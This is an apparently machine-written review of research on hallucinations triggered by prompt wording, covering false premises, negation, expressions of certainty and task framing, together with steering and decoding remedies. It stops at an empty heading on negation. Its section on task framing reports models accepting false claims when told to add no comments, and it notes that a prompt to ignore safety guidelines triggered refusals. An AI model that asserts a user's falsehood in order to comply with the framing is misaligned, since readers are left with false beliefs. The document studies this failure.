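# Reducing hallucinations triggered by particular wordings in language models

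## What a wording-triggered hallucination is and where a remedy can act

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. A small change in a question can change its answer from true to false. For example, a model answers 1921 when asked when Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics, but when asked why he received the 1920 prize, it gives a reason. Einstein received the 1921 prize, and the 1920 prize went to Charles Edouard Guillaume, according to the Nobel organisation's page *Nobel Prize in Physics 1920*. The example comes from *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which found the pattern to be common. The researchers used only films whose release year Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat stated correctly when asked directly. When a question gave a false year for one of these films, the model mentioned the true year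 in only 24.3% of its answers.

The answer about 1920 is a hallucination, meaning a fluent assertion by a model that is false or has no support in the source the user told it to use. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text and with established fact, and it puts every unverifiable statement in the last group. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for falsehoods that a model produces unprompted, so going along with a user's mistake counts as a different fault. The broader usage suits the Einstein case better, because the reader ends up with a false belief about 1920 whether the user or the model introduced it.

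A false premise, an untrue statement that the asker takes for granted, triggers the error. It is one kind of cue, which is any feature of a prompt's wording that changes the error rate without changing the knowledge needed to answer. To show that a feature is a cue, an experimenter needs matched pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the cue is present. For example, "Why did Einstein receive the 1920 prize?" should be paired with "Why did Einstein receive the 1921 prize?" "When did Einstein receive the prize?" is a different question, so it can't serve as the partner, but it can be used to check that the model has the fact.

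### The cues

*SymLoc* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2025) gives a sample question for each of four further cues: negation, exceptions, numbers and unfamiliar names. The negation question is "Which of these countries is not a member of the Arctic Council?", and a model that overlooks the "not" names a member. An exception is a case that breaks a general rule, such as the mammal that lays eggs. The number question asks in what year a treaty came into force, and the name question asks what position a Dr. Elena Foster holds at a little-known institute. Models often invent facts about names, especially rare or fictional ones, according to *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* (2025). *SymLoc* also lists modifiers, but its software rule for them flags any adjective, adverb or verb. Almost every question contains one of those, so the category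 is useless as a cue.

Names and numbers fit the definition of a cue less well than negation does. Replacing an obscure name with a famous one changes the knowledge the question requires, so a higher error rate on obscure names may come from a gap in the training data and have little to do with wording.

Two more cues concern how the user presents a claim. One is an expression of certainty, as in "I am quite sure Einstein's prize was the 1920 one; remind me what it was for." The other is task framing that discourages correction, which Chen and colleagues build from a task background, an output specification and an instruction not to add comments. An example would be a request for a two-sentence museum label about Einstein's 1920 prize, with no comments added. Each of their matched pairs presents the same false claim once alone and once inside such a task, so they test the framing while holding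 the falsehood constant.

Ordinary rephrasing does not seem to trigger hallucinations. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models questions in two versions, one close to the text of a Wikipedia page and one in natural wording. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference between the versions in any of 104 statistical tests.

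### Missing knowledge and hallucination despite knowledge

A model can get a date in Einstein's life wrong because it never learned the date, or it can get it wrong even though it answers correctly when asked plainly. The second case is hallucination despite knowledge. "Knowledge" here means reliably answering a direct question correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) test for it in *HACK* by asking a model each trivia question six times, once taking its most probable answer and five times sampling with some randomness. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six responses are correct, and as not knowing it if none are. Fewer than 6% of questions fall in between, and the researchers exclude them.

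They then asked the model the known questions again with different prompts. Some impersonate a hesitant user, some describe a weak student who only needs to pass a test, and others just demand accuracy. The model now answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions wrongly, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Even prompts demanding accuracy caused errors. With one of them, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the arctic fox.

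These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The test for knowledge showed the model three worked examples and the later prompts showed it one, so the two are not strictly matched. The pool also contained only questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six, so changing the prompt could only reduce the number of correct answers. Calderon and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores, in which losses on some facts and gains on others could cancel out. This may be why they saw no effect of phrasing where Simhi and colleagues saw a modest one.

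In large recent models, most errors are apparently of the second kind. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as "encoded" if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95–98% of the study's 2,150 facts, and failures to recall an encoded fact make up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. The standard for recall is demanding, since a model must answer four questions about the fact, two of which run in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. For example, a model fails if it can name the place where a band first played but not the band that first played there. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, which is likely to be in the models' training data, so recall failures would presumably make up a smaller share of errors on obscure material.

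A remedy that adds no facts is best suited to hallucination despite knowledge, because it can only change which of the things already stored in the model appear in its output. If the model has stored the year 1921, weakening the influence of "1920" may allow the correct year to appear. If it has not, the remedy can at best lead the model to answer that it doesn't know, and a correct answer requires further training or a source to consult. The steering experiments of Simhi and colleagues support this, since their intervention corrected a clearly larger share of the errors made despite knowledge than of those caused by missing knowledge.

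### One prompt, from tokens to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and remedies differ mainly in where they act in a transformer's computation. Given the prompt "Why did Einstein win the 1920 Nobel Prize?", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector of several thousand numbers for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

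The first part consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the position the model is processing. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights sum to 1, and the head builds its output from the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector derived from position $j$. At the question mark, one head might draw mostly on "Einstein" and another mostly on "1920". The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. Following earlier studies, Yuan and colleagues assume that the feed-forward layers store the facts and the heads carry them to where the answer forms.

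Neither part overwrites its input. Each adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the state of the stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the contribution of the attention heads, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward layer. The vector a layer computes for a given position is called an activation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding rule chooses a token (greedy decoding takes the most probable), the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. The year in the question and the year in the model's memory can therefore both contribute to the same sum, and the logits show which year scores higher.

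Much depends on the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, whereas a random first token made every model worse. (They call the helpful token a "cue", which is nearly the opposite of the sense used above.) The correct token gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error does not necessarily mean that the model knew the fact, though the models' own sampled reasoning also reached the correct answer in most of these cases. The study did not involve misleading wording, but it suggests that a remedy that takes effect only after the first word of an answer will often be too late.

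A remedy can enter at five places:

| Place | What changes | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The stored numbers that training produced | Targeted fine-tuning: further training on examples, or of components, chosen to change how the model responds to one cue |
| Attention | What certain heads copy from the words of the cue | Restriction of those heads while the model runs |
| Activations | The vectors inside the model | Activation steering: changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, without retraining |
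| Token scores | The logits, just before the choice of a token | Contrastive decoding: choosing the next token by comparing two sets of predictions, one of which carries more of the unwanted influence |
| Prompt | The text that the model receives | An instruction, for example to check the question's assumptions first |

For the Einstein question, contrastive decoding might compare the logits for the full question with those for a copy in which the year is blank, then lower the scores of tokens that ranked highly because of "1920". *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts remedies by whether they apply to data, training or inference (the running of a finished model). Only the first row of the table involves training. The other four don't change the weights, so they are easier to try and easy to switch off. Access matters more in practice. The first three rows generally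 require the model's internals and the fourth requires its token scores, but any user can add an instruction, which makes it the obvious remedy to compare the others with.

### Four measurements

The first thing to measure is the number of errors on prompts that contain the cue. This number is easy to bring down by bad means. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester has 100 questions with a false premise, their 100 partners with a true premise, and 50 arithmetic problems:

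| | Errors, false premise (of 100) | Errors, true premise (of 100) | Over-corrections, true premise (of 100) | Arithmetic correct (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Model refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Model disputes every premise | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| A useful remedy | 20 | 5 | 4 | 39 |

The model that refuses everything makes no errors, with or without the cue, so anyone who reads only the first two columns will prefer it to the useful remedy. Its drawback appears under over-correction, which means challenging a true premise, or declining a question the model could have answered, after a remedy is in place. The figure is 95 rather than 100 because the untreated model would have got the other five wrong anyway. A model that disputes every premise looks just as good in the first column, but its false claim that Einstein did not win the 1921 prize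 counts as both an error and an over-correction. Zhang and colleagues list the evasive "I don't know" as a fault separate from hallucination, so a count of hallucinations will miss it.

A test that counts correct answers rather than false ones can identify a model that refuses every question. To identify a model that disputes every premise, the test must also include questions with true premises. The second and third measurements come from these true-premise questions, which are paired with the false-premise ones.

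The fourth is performance on unrelated tasks, because changes to weights or activations usually also affect behaviours other than the intended one. Chen and colleagues compared two methods of their own with four earlier ones on two models, and only one of the six preserved reasoning ability in both models.

All four measurements apply to the model on which they were made. A remedy generalises across sizes if it keeps its benefit in models with more or fewer parameters (the numbers set during training), either unchanged or after refitting. Experimenters can reuse an instruction unchanged in another model, but they usually have to compute a new steering vector because models of different sizes tend to have activations of different lengths. The number of errors a remedy can repair also depends on model size. Calderon and colleagues found that, in Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion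 parameters lacked 85% of the tested facts and the one with 27 billion lacked 23%, so a remedy that adds no facts has far fewer facts to draw on in the smaller model.

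## Studies that count errors in questions containing a cue

The easiest way to look for cues is to label the wording features of existing questions and count how often a model answers wrongly when each feature is present. In an early attempt, *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023) gave 2,500 New York Times tweets as prompts to 15 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, and paid crowd workers to mark invented people, places, numbers and acronyms in the output. They scored each prompt for readability (from sentence length and syllables per word), formality (the balance of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections) and concreteness (the average of published ratings for its words). The models hallucinated less on more formal and more concrete prompts, but hallucination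 showed no clear relationship to readability. They call the study preliminary and report these results only as charts.

The tweets differed in subject as well as style, so the formal ones may have been about better-documented events. The paper's example of an improved prompt has a similar problem. When the original prompt is "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?", the model wrongly answers that British companies did. The improved prompt is a question about which American merchant owned the ship *Dartmouth*, so it already includes the fact that the model got wrong.

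### Error rates by tag

Lamba and colleagues looked for more specific cues in two papers. The first, *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* (September 2025), covers Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *SymLoc* followed in November and added Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both papers use questions from two public test sets, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, tagged for modifiers, named entities, numbers, negation and exceptions. The stated sample was 100 questions from each set in the first paper, and 1,000 from HaluEval and all 817 from TruthfulQA in *SymLoc*. Each question appeared in three formats: an open question, a multiple-choice question with three options, and a list from which the model had to pick the odd one out. The error rate for a tag is the share of questions with that tag that the model answered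 wrongly.

In the September study, the average error rate fell from 79.0% in the 2B model to 73.6% in the 9B and 63.9% in the 27B. The researchers concluded that larger models improve modestly but remain vulnerable to the same cues. The error rate fell much less on open questions. The ten published rates for each model (five tags in two test sets) average 88.2% for the 2B and 84.5% for the 27B, and none of the 27B rates is below 76%. Most of the overall 15-point fall must therefore come from the two formats in which the model chooses from a short list, but the paper has no table of error rates for those. The researchers also name open questions as the hardest format in the introduction but multiple choice in the results.

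The next table gives the error rates in *SymLoc* for open HaluEval questions, in percent. The question counts and the 27B column are calculated from the paper's breakdown by question length, because its printed 27B rates are unreliable, as explained below.

| Tag | Questions (of 1,000) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | 963 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
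| Named entities | 810 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 81.9 |
| Numbers | 383 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| Negation | 175 | 82.3 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 81.1 |
| Exceptions | 99 | 90.9 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 76.8 | 83.8 |

The modifier tag includes verbs, so it covers 96% of the questions, and its row is roughly the error rate for the whole test set. All five models have slightly lower error rates than this on questions containing names or negations, whereas the rates should be higher if those cues triggered hallucinations. All five have slightly higher error rates on questions containing exceptions, but there are only 99 of these, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

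The tags also overlap, averaging 2.4 per question. A wrong answer to *SymLoc*'s sample question about Dr. Elena Foster's position counts as an error for both named entities and modifiers, the latter because "hold" is a verb. Lamba and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap makes it hard to isolate a trigger.

### Why a high error rate does not identify a cause

Even if every tag were correct, these counts could not show that a cue causes errors, because neither study includes matched pairs of questions with and without the cue. A model that wrongly answers 84% of questions containing a name might do just as badly on equally hard questions without one.

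Both test sets are difficult for reasons unrelated to the tags. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They discarded the ones GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and used what they had learned to write 380 more. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval* to test whether models can recognise hallucinations, rather than whether they can answer the questions. According to *aiXamine* (2025), HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, which often requires combining several facts from Wikipedia. Each question comes with a passage containing the relevant knowledge (*CHORD*, 2026), but the prompts that Lamba and colleagues print don't mention a passage. Without it, a model may fail because it never learned the fact.

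Lin and colleagues controlled for the form of their questions by changing one to three words in each, which kept the form but made it a question about ordinary trivia or common sense. The largest GPT-3 model answered these altered questions truthfully at a high rate. Most of them would still contain a verb and so still carry the modifier tag, which suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the grammar, made the originals hard.

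Some of the error rates are also hard to believe. In *SymLoc*, Gemma-2-2B gets wrong 770 of the 772 TruthfulQA questions that contain a modifier, whereas the best model that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the full set. Neither paper by Lamba and colleagues describes how they judged answers. The rates may be this high because they required a close match with a reference answer. In that case, a true answer in different words would count as a hallucination, as would "I don't know", which Lin and colleagues count as truthful.

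### Recalculating the counts

Both papers also break the results down by question length, in tables that use a different denominator from the main ones. In the September study, Gemma-2-2B has a 70% error rate on HaluEval questions with a negation, but the length table gives no more than 8.3% for negation at any length. An overall error rate can't be higher than the rate at every length, so the figures make sense only if the length table divides by all questions of a given length, whether or not they contain a negation.

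This undermines the researchers' conclusion about length. The figure for numbers rises from 10.5% in questions under 10 tokens to 50.5% in questions of 20 to 29 tokens, mainly because longer questions are more likely to contain a number. Similarly, negation and exceptions seem to cause few problems at any length because they are rare.

The September percentages fit a sample of 500 questions per test set, five times the stated 100. That would mean 479 of the HaluEval questions contain a modifier, 10 a negation and 5 an exception. The error rates for negation and exceptions are round numbers because so few questions contain them, and the rise in the negation rate from 70% in the two smaller models to 80% in the 27B model is one more wrong answer. In *SymLoc*, 17.5% of HaluEval questions are tagged for negation, up from 2%. That change is far too large to be chance, so the researchers probably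 altered the tagging rule between the papers, and "negation" may not mean the same thing in both.

A more serious problem with the 27B results is that all ten rates for open questions are identical in the two papers to the second decimal place, although the sample grew. One of them is an 80.00% error rate on HaluEval questions that contain an exception. *SymLoc* has 99 such questions, and no whole number of errors out of 99 gives 80.00%, so the researchers must have carried the column over from the earlier paper.

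The correction is small for HaluEval, but for TruthfulQA it removes the larger model's advantage. According to the printed table, the error rate on questions with a modifier falls from 99.2% in the 9B model to 86.2% in the 27B model. The length table implies a 27B rate of 99.6%, so the printed improvement comes from comparing two different samples.

### The claim about layers 2 to 4

*SymLoc* also tries to find where in the model hallucinations begin. For each layer, the researchers measure how much attention the tagged words receive. If a question has $T$ tokens, $n$ of them carry the tag and occupy the set of positions $S$, and layer $l$ has $H$ attention heads, the measure is

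$$a_l = \frac{1}{nHT}\sum_{j \in S}\,\sum_{i \ge j}\,\sum_{h} A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

This is the average weight that a position in the text gives to a tagged word. The researchers calculate it for every question, repeat this four times, and take the standard deviation of the results. They call this "symbolic attention variance" and treat a high value as a sign that the model is processing the cue unstably.

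Lamba and colleagues show curves for four models, but not for Gemma-2-27B. The standard deviation peaks in layers 2 to 4 in all four. In Gemma-2-2B it reaches about 0.17 in layer 2 and settles at 0.05 to 0.08 in deeper layers. Negation and exceptions vary most. Lamba and colleagues conclude that hallucinations begin in these early layers and propose targeting those layers with interventions.

However, the measure would vary widely even in a model that never made a mistake. The weights from each position sum to 1, so the average token receives 0.1 in a question of 10 tokens and 0.025 in a question of 40. Early words can also receive attention from more positions than late ones. A question usually has only one negation word but several modifiers, and an average over one word is noisier than an average over several. This alone could explain why negation varies more.

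Word order may also explain much of the researchers' other evidence. They report that in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, the "not" in "Which of these countries is not a member of the Arctic Council?" receives attention of 0.045, while "which" receives 0.115. They interpret this as the model neglecting the cue. But a large gap would appear without any neglect of the negation if every position spread its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. For the question alone, with one token per word and one for the question mark, "which" would then receive 0.24 and "not" 0.07.

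To link the early peak to hallucination, the researchers would need to show that it is higher when the model answers wrongly, or higher for tagged words than for other words. They make neither comparison, although Gemma-2-2B correctly answered 150 of the HaluEval questions that contain a modifier, enough for a first look. High attention to a word also doesn't guarantee that the word affects the answer. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a small experiment on a different problem, the inserted text that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour.

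Lamba and colleagues tested no intervention. A direct test would change the attention in layers 2 to 4 and count the errors again, as later experiments do with selected heads. Some indirect evidence from models that answer questions about images points to deeper layers. In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), 55.4% of the captions written by the unmodified LLaVA-7B mentioned an object that was not in the picture. Adjusting attention in layers 0 to 5 reduced this only to 53.2%, whereas adjusting layers 5 to 32 reduced it to 16.8%. Steering in layers 1 to 4 caused runaway repetition in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), and *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) found the largest reductions in middle-to-late layers. The early layers of these models also combine image and text, so the best layers to adjust may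 be different in a text-only model.

### A larger study with statistical controls

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, also tagged existing questions, but they used a regression to estimate each feature's association with the risk of wrong answers while holding the other features constant. They used 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and 17 features of wording and content. GPT-4o wrote and answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers sorted the questions into three risk groups: those with no wrong answers, one to three, or at least four.

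Vague questions did worst, with lack of specificity multiplying the odds of being in a higher risk group by 2.38. Complex clauses multiplied the odds by 1.76 and negation by 1.36. Named entities, one of the main triggers according to Lamba and colleagues, had an odds ratio of 1.009, which was not statistically significant. However, famous and obscure names share a single tag, so obscure names could still be a problem.

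These ratios come from a version of the regression that does not adjust for the dataset. Watson and colleagues therefore also compared questions with and without each feature after weighting them to be similar in dataset, question format and other features. In this comparison, vagueness raised the probability that a question was in the highest risk group by about 21 percentage points, and named entities made no difference. They gave no estimate for negation because two-thirds of the questions had an estimated probability of containing a negation below 5% or above 95%, which left too few comparable questions.

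The study provides little evidence about false premises because its presupposition tag also covers true presuppositions and applies to 87% of the questions. The tag's odds ratio was 1.06. Some other results are hard to interpret. Clause complexity as tagged by GPT-4o is associated with higher risk, but the number of clauses counted by a parser is associated with lower risk.

Watson and colleagues describe their findings as associations and make no causal claims. They tested only GPT-4o, which also did much of the tagging. The paraphrases also make it harder to isolate the effect of wording, because a question's risk group depends on six rewordings, some of which may have lost the negation or nested clause for which the original was tagged.

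## Experiments that compare the same question with and without the cue

A matched pair holds the subject of the question constant, which a tagged dataset does not. Suppose a model objects when asked to summarize Einstein's Nobel acceptance speech on relativity (he won for the photoelectric effect). If it writes the summary when the request also specifies 50 words and a particular format, and the same change occurs across many such pairs, the extra text caused it.

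Comparing a question with and without the cue doesn't show which property of the added text changed the model's answer. The version with the cue can be longer, call for a different kind of answer and leave less room for a correction. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can add the parts one at a time, or add irrelevant text instead. Negation is harder to test this way because adding "not" also changes the correct answer, so an unchanged answer indicates an error.

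### False claims inside routine tasks

Chen and colleagues made this comparison with 300 false premises, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and the researchers checked by hand. One is the Einstein speech. Another is that Tesla launched the Model S in 2008, which appears in a request for the car's key features at launch. The car reached customers in 2012. The second condition adds task framing around the same words, such as a statement that the user is a graduate student who wants LaTeX output and no extra comments. A language model that was given the error in each premise judged the responses. Its judgments of whether a response corrected the error matched human labels in 93.5% of 200 sampled cases.

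Without the added context, the eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the premises. Yuan and colleagues found a far lower rate, 24.3%, for Llama-2-13b-chat on questions about films, although the questions differ between the two studies. The next table gives the percentages with the context present. "Accepted" means that the model treated the false claim as fact without hedging.

| Model | Corrected alone | Accepted in at least one of up to ten contexts (of those corrected alone) | Accepted in a single full context |
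|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 47.4 | not given |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 46.0 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 19.3 | not clearly given |

The paper's headline range of 19% to 90% comes from the middle column, which counts a failure if a model accepts a claim in any of up to ten contexts, but tests the claim alone only once. A model that accepted 30% of false claims at random would accept a given claim at least once in ten tries 97% of the time ($1 - 0.7^{10}$). Grok accepted 5.0% of the bare premises, and even at that rate the figure would be 40% over ten independent tries. The last column better reflects what a user would see in one request. The effect in that column is still large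 for four of the five models, since none of the five accepted more than 5.0% of the premises without a context.

Chen and colleagues also added the parts of the context one at a time, in six models. The task background raised the acceptance rate by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. A word limit added 8.9 points, a mild instruction to leave out extras added 10.1, and the full context added 32.6. Prompt length alone is unlikely to explain these increases, because the task background also makes the prompt longer.

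The study varied the length of the requested answer to test whether models omit corrections for lack of space. Gemini accepted more claims when it had more room, 29.3% with a limit of 50 words and 39.5% with a limit of 3,000. With no limit, its rate fell to 14.7%, and Grok's fell to 14.0%, from between 19.6% and 28.0% with limits. The researchers describe this as a sharp drop, but GPT-5.1's rate fell only from 11.7% at 3,000 words to 11.3% without a limit, and DeepSeek's was the same without a limit as at 200 words. Gemini and Grok may treat any stated limit as a sign that the user wants a piece of writing delivered.

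More explicit instructions had larger effects. Telling the model not to verify the basics raised Gemini's rate from 29.0% to 84.0%, and asking it to state the claim as fact, without caveats, raised it to 97.3%. Because the latter prompt asks the model not to correct the claim, the result is better described as following an instruction than as an effect of wording. The sample prompts also change the user's claimed identity and the word limit from one level to the next, so it is hard to attribute the increases to the instructions alone. At the most extreme level, which told the model to ignore its safety guidelines, acceptance fell in all four models tested. The researchers suggest that this phrase triggers refusals learned in safety training.

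### Does the model register the error?

Qwen3.5-9B corrected 134 false premises when they were presented alone but accepted each of them in at least one context. Chen and colleagues compared the model's activations and attention with and without the context, and concluded that the model registers the error in both cases but does not correct it when the context is present.

Their main evidence is that the activations at the words of the false claim are almost identical in the two conditions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. The perplexity of those words, which measures how improbable they are under the model, also correlates at 0.96 across the pairs. But activations at a given word depend only on that word and the ones before it. In the sample prompts, the output specification and the instruction to leave out extras come after the claim, so the most influential parts of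 the context can't affect these measurements. The activations would be much the same whether or not the model had recognized the claim as false. A better test of recognition would compare the false claim with a true version, such as the Model S launching in 2012.

At the last word of the prompt, just before the answer begins, activations from the two conditions overlap in layers 3 to 7 and separate clearly in layers 11 to 23. The researchers interpret this as the model settling on whether to comply. However, every prompt in the corrected group is bare and every prompt in the accepted group has a context, so the separation may only reflect the presence of task instructions. Qwen also corrected 157 premises in every context it received, and adding those prompts would show whether the activations differ with the context or with the outcome. The attention results have the same weakness. Attention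 from the last position to the claim was about 0.6 times as high with a context as without one in early layers, and 2 to 2.3 times as high in later layers.

### Remedies for task framing

The study tests two remedies. Correction Direction Steering (CDS) takes the average difference between last-position activations in 30 separate pairs and adds it at layer 11 as the model writes. Dynamic Payload Amplification (DPA) needs no example pairs. It finds the words whose share of attention rises most between early and late layers, averages their activations at the final layer and adds the result to the last position. Chen and colleagues compared CDS and DPA with a fact-checking instruction and three published methods: ITI and TAE, which steer attention heads towards truthful answers, and DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and late layers. MMLU-Pro is a test of general reasoning, and all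 figures are percentages.

| Remedy | Qwen3.5-9B: corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B: corrected | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 77.6 | 39.6 | 21.4 |
| Instruction | 20.5 | 78.9 | 38.1 | 20.6 |
| ITI | 12.7 | 79.8 | 20.1 | 10.0 |
| TAE | 23.1 | 75.0 | 55.9 | 23.6 |
| DoLa | 34.3 | 75.9 | 50.8 | 24.6 |
| CDS | 58.2 | 61.0 | 53.7 | 34.0 |
| DPA | 32.8 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 28.8 |

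Qwen starts at zero because the researchers selected the 134 premises it had accepted, so any disturbance could raise its score but not lower it. Adding a random vector of the same strength corrected 10% of a 20-premise subset. Llama is a fairer test because the researchers did not select the premises for its mistakes. CDS raised Llama's score by 14 points and the instruction did not raise it at all, but the differences between CDS, DPA, DoLa and TAE were not statistically significant. The scoring also differs, since partial corrections count for Qwen but not for Llama.

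The reasoning scores come from only 233 questions and leave out any answer that ran past the length limit. The paper gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for Qwen, but a sample of that size implies about 5. The 17-point loss under CDS is too large to be sampling noise, but DPA's 9-point gain needs replication before anyone relies on it. More fundamentally, the benchmark contains no true premises, so it can't measure over-correction.

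### Expressions of certainty

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) kept each trivia question fixed and added one of 50 phrases to vary the certainty expressed. A typical prompt is "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", which the model completes. The user never proposes an answer, so the added phrase doesn't introduce a false claim.

OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci answered less accurately after phrases expressing certainty (40% on average) than after phrases expressing doubt (47%). On one question set, its accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". It was 63% with the plain question, so some of the loss may come from adding any phrase at all. The worst phrases contained verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, like "realize". Davinci named only 14% of capital cities correctly with "We realize it's...",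 but 100% with many other phrases.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five more OpenAI models. The advantage of hedges over expressions of certainty grew with size within the GPT-3 series, from −1.2 points in Ada, the smallest, to 1.5 in Babbage, 2.0 in Curie and 7.6 in Davinci. It then shrank to 5.3 points in the instruction-trained text-davinci-003 and 2.9 in GPT-4. They state that hedges did better in all six models, but their figures for Ada show the reverse.

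The researchers looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of training text. In the part taken from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur about twice as often in answers as in questions. A model that imitates this text might associate certainty with people who don't know the answer. This explanation is plausible for models that mainly continue text, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the training data.

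Later work attaches the certainty to a claim. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, appended a suggestion to each prompt in a weak, medium or strong form, once favouring an answer A and once opposing it. They measured the effect in six models as

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(A \mid \text{user favours } A) + 10^{-6}}{P(A \mid \text{user opposes } A) + 10^{-6}}$$

where $P$ is the share of prompts on which the model chose A. A score of 0 means the suggestion had no effect, and 1 means the model chose A ten times as often when the user favoured it. The score generally rose with the user's certainty. For Google's Gemma 3 4B on debate questions, suggestions phrased as commands scored 0.26 in the weak form and 0.86 in the strong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the other way on these questions, against users who sounded certain.

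The study's highest score, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, is close to the maximum the formula allows. Scores this high occur when a model never chooses A after the user opposes it, so their size depends mostly on the arbitrary constant $10^{-6}$. The questions concern moral judgements, preferences and contested issues, which have no known correct answers. The results therefore show that assertiveness changes a model's stated opinion, but not that it leads the model to produce false statements. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding that models agree more with users who make statements than with users who ask questions, and most with users who express conviction.

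### Weak hints about checkable facts

In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) tested hints on questions about software versions, which have definite answers. Each item asks whether a version number satisfies a rule. For example, 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1" in Cargo, the package manager for Rust, because Cargo interprets ">1" as 2.0.0 or later. The researchers added a tentative hint ("I think the answer is...") that was true, false or uninformative to the 61 items that were hardest for models. The table shows accuracy in percent, from a single run.

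| Model | True hint | False hint | Uninformative hint | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 74 | 72 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56 | 57 | 49 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 62 | 57 | 57 |

Chen and Liu conclude that models adopt correct hints and resist weak false ones. Claude Sonnet's results fit this conclusion well, since a model that merely copied the hint would have done much worse when the hint was false. But the three OpenAI models did at least as well with false hints as with true ones, so the content of the hint apparently did not affect them. The choice of items probably contributed to their gains. Every answer is either true or false, so a model that starts at 39% is below chance, and almost any disturbance will move it towards 50%.

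The researchers suggest that their false hints were not assertive enough to mislead. They didn't try strongly worded hints, so the experiment can't show whether this explanation is right. A useful follow-up would present the same 61 items with hints worded as "I think", "I'm sure" and "the documentation confirms", each with a true and a false answer. This would apply the graded certainty of *SWAY* to questions that have a correct answer.

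### Negation and model size

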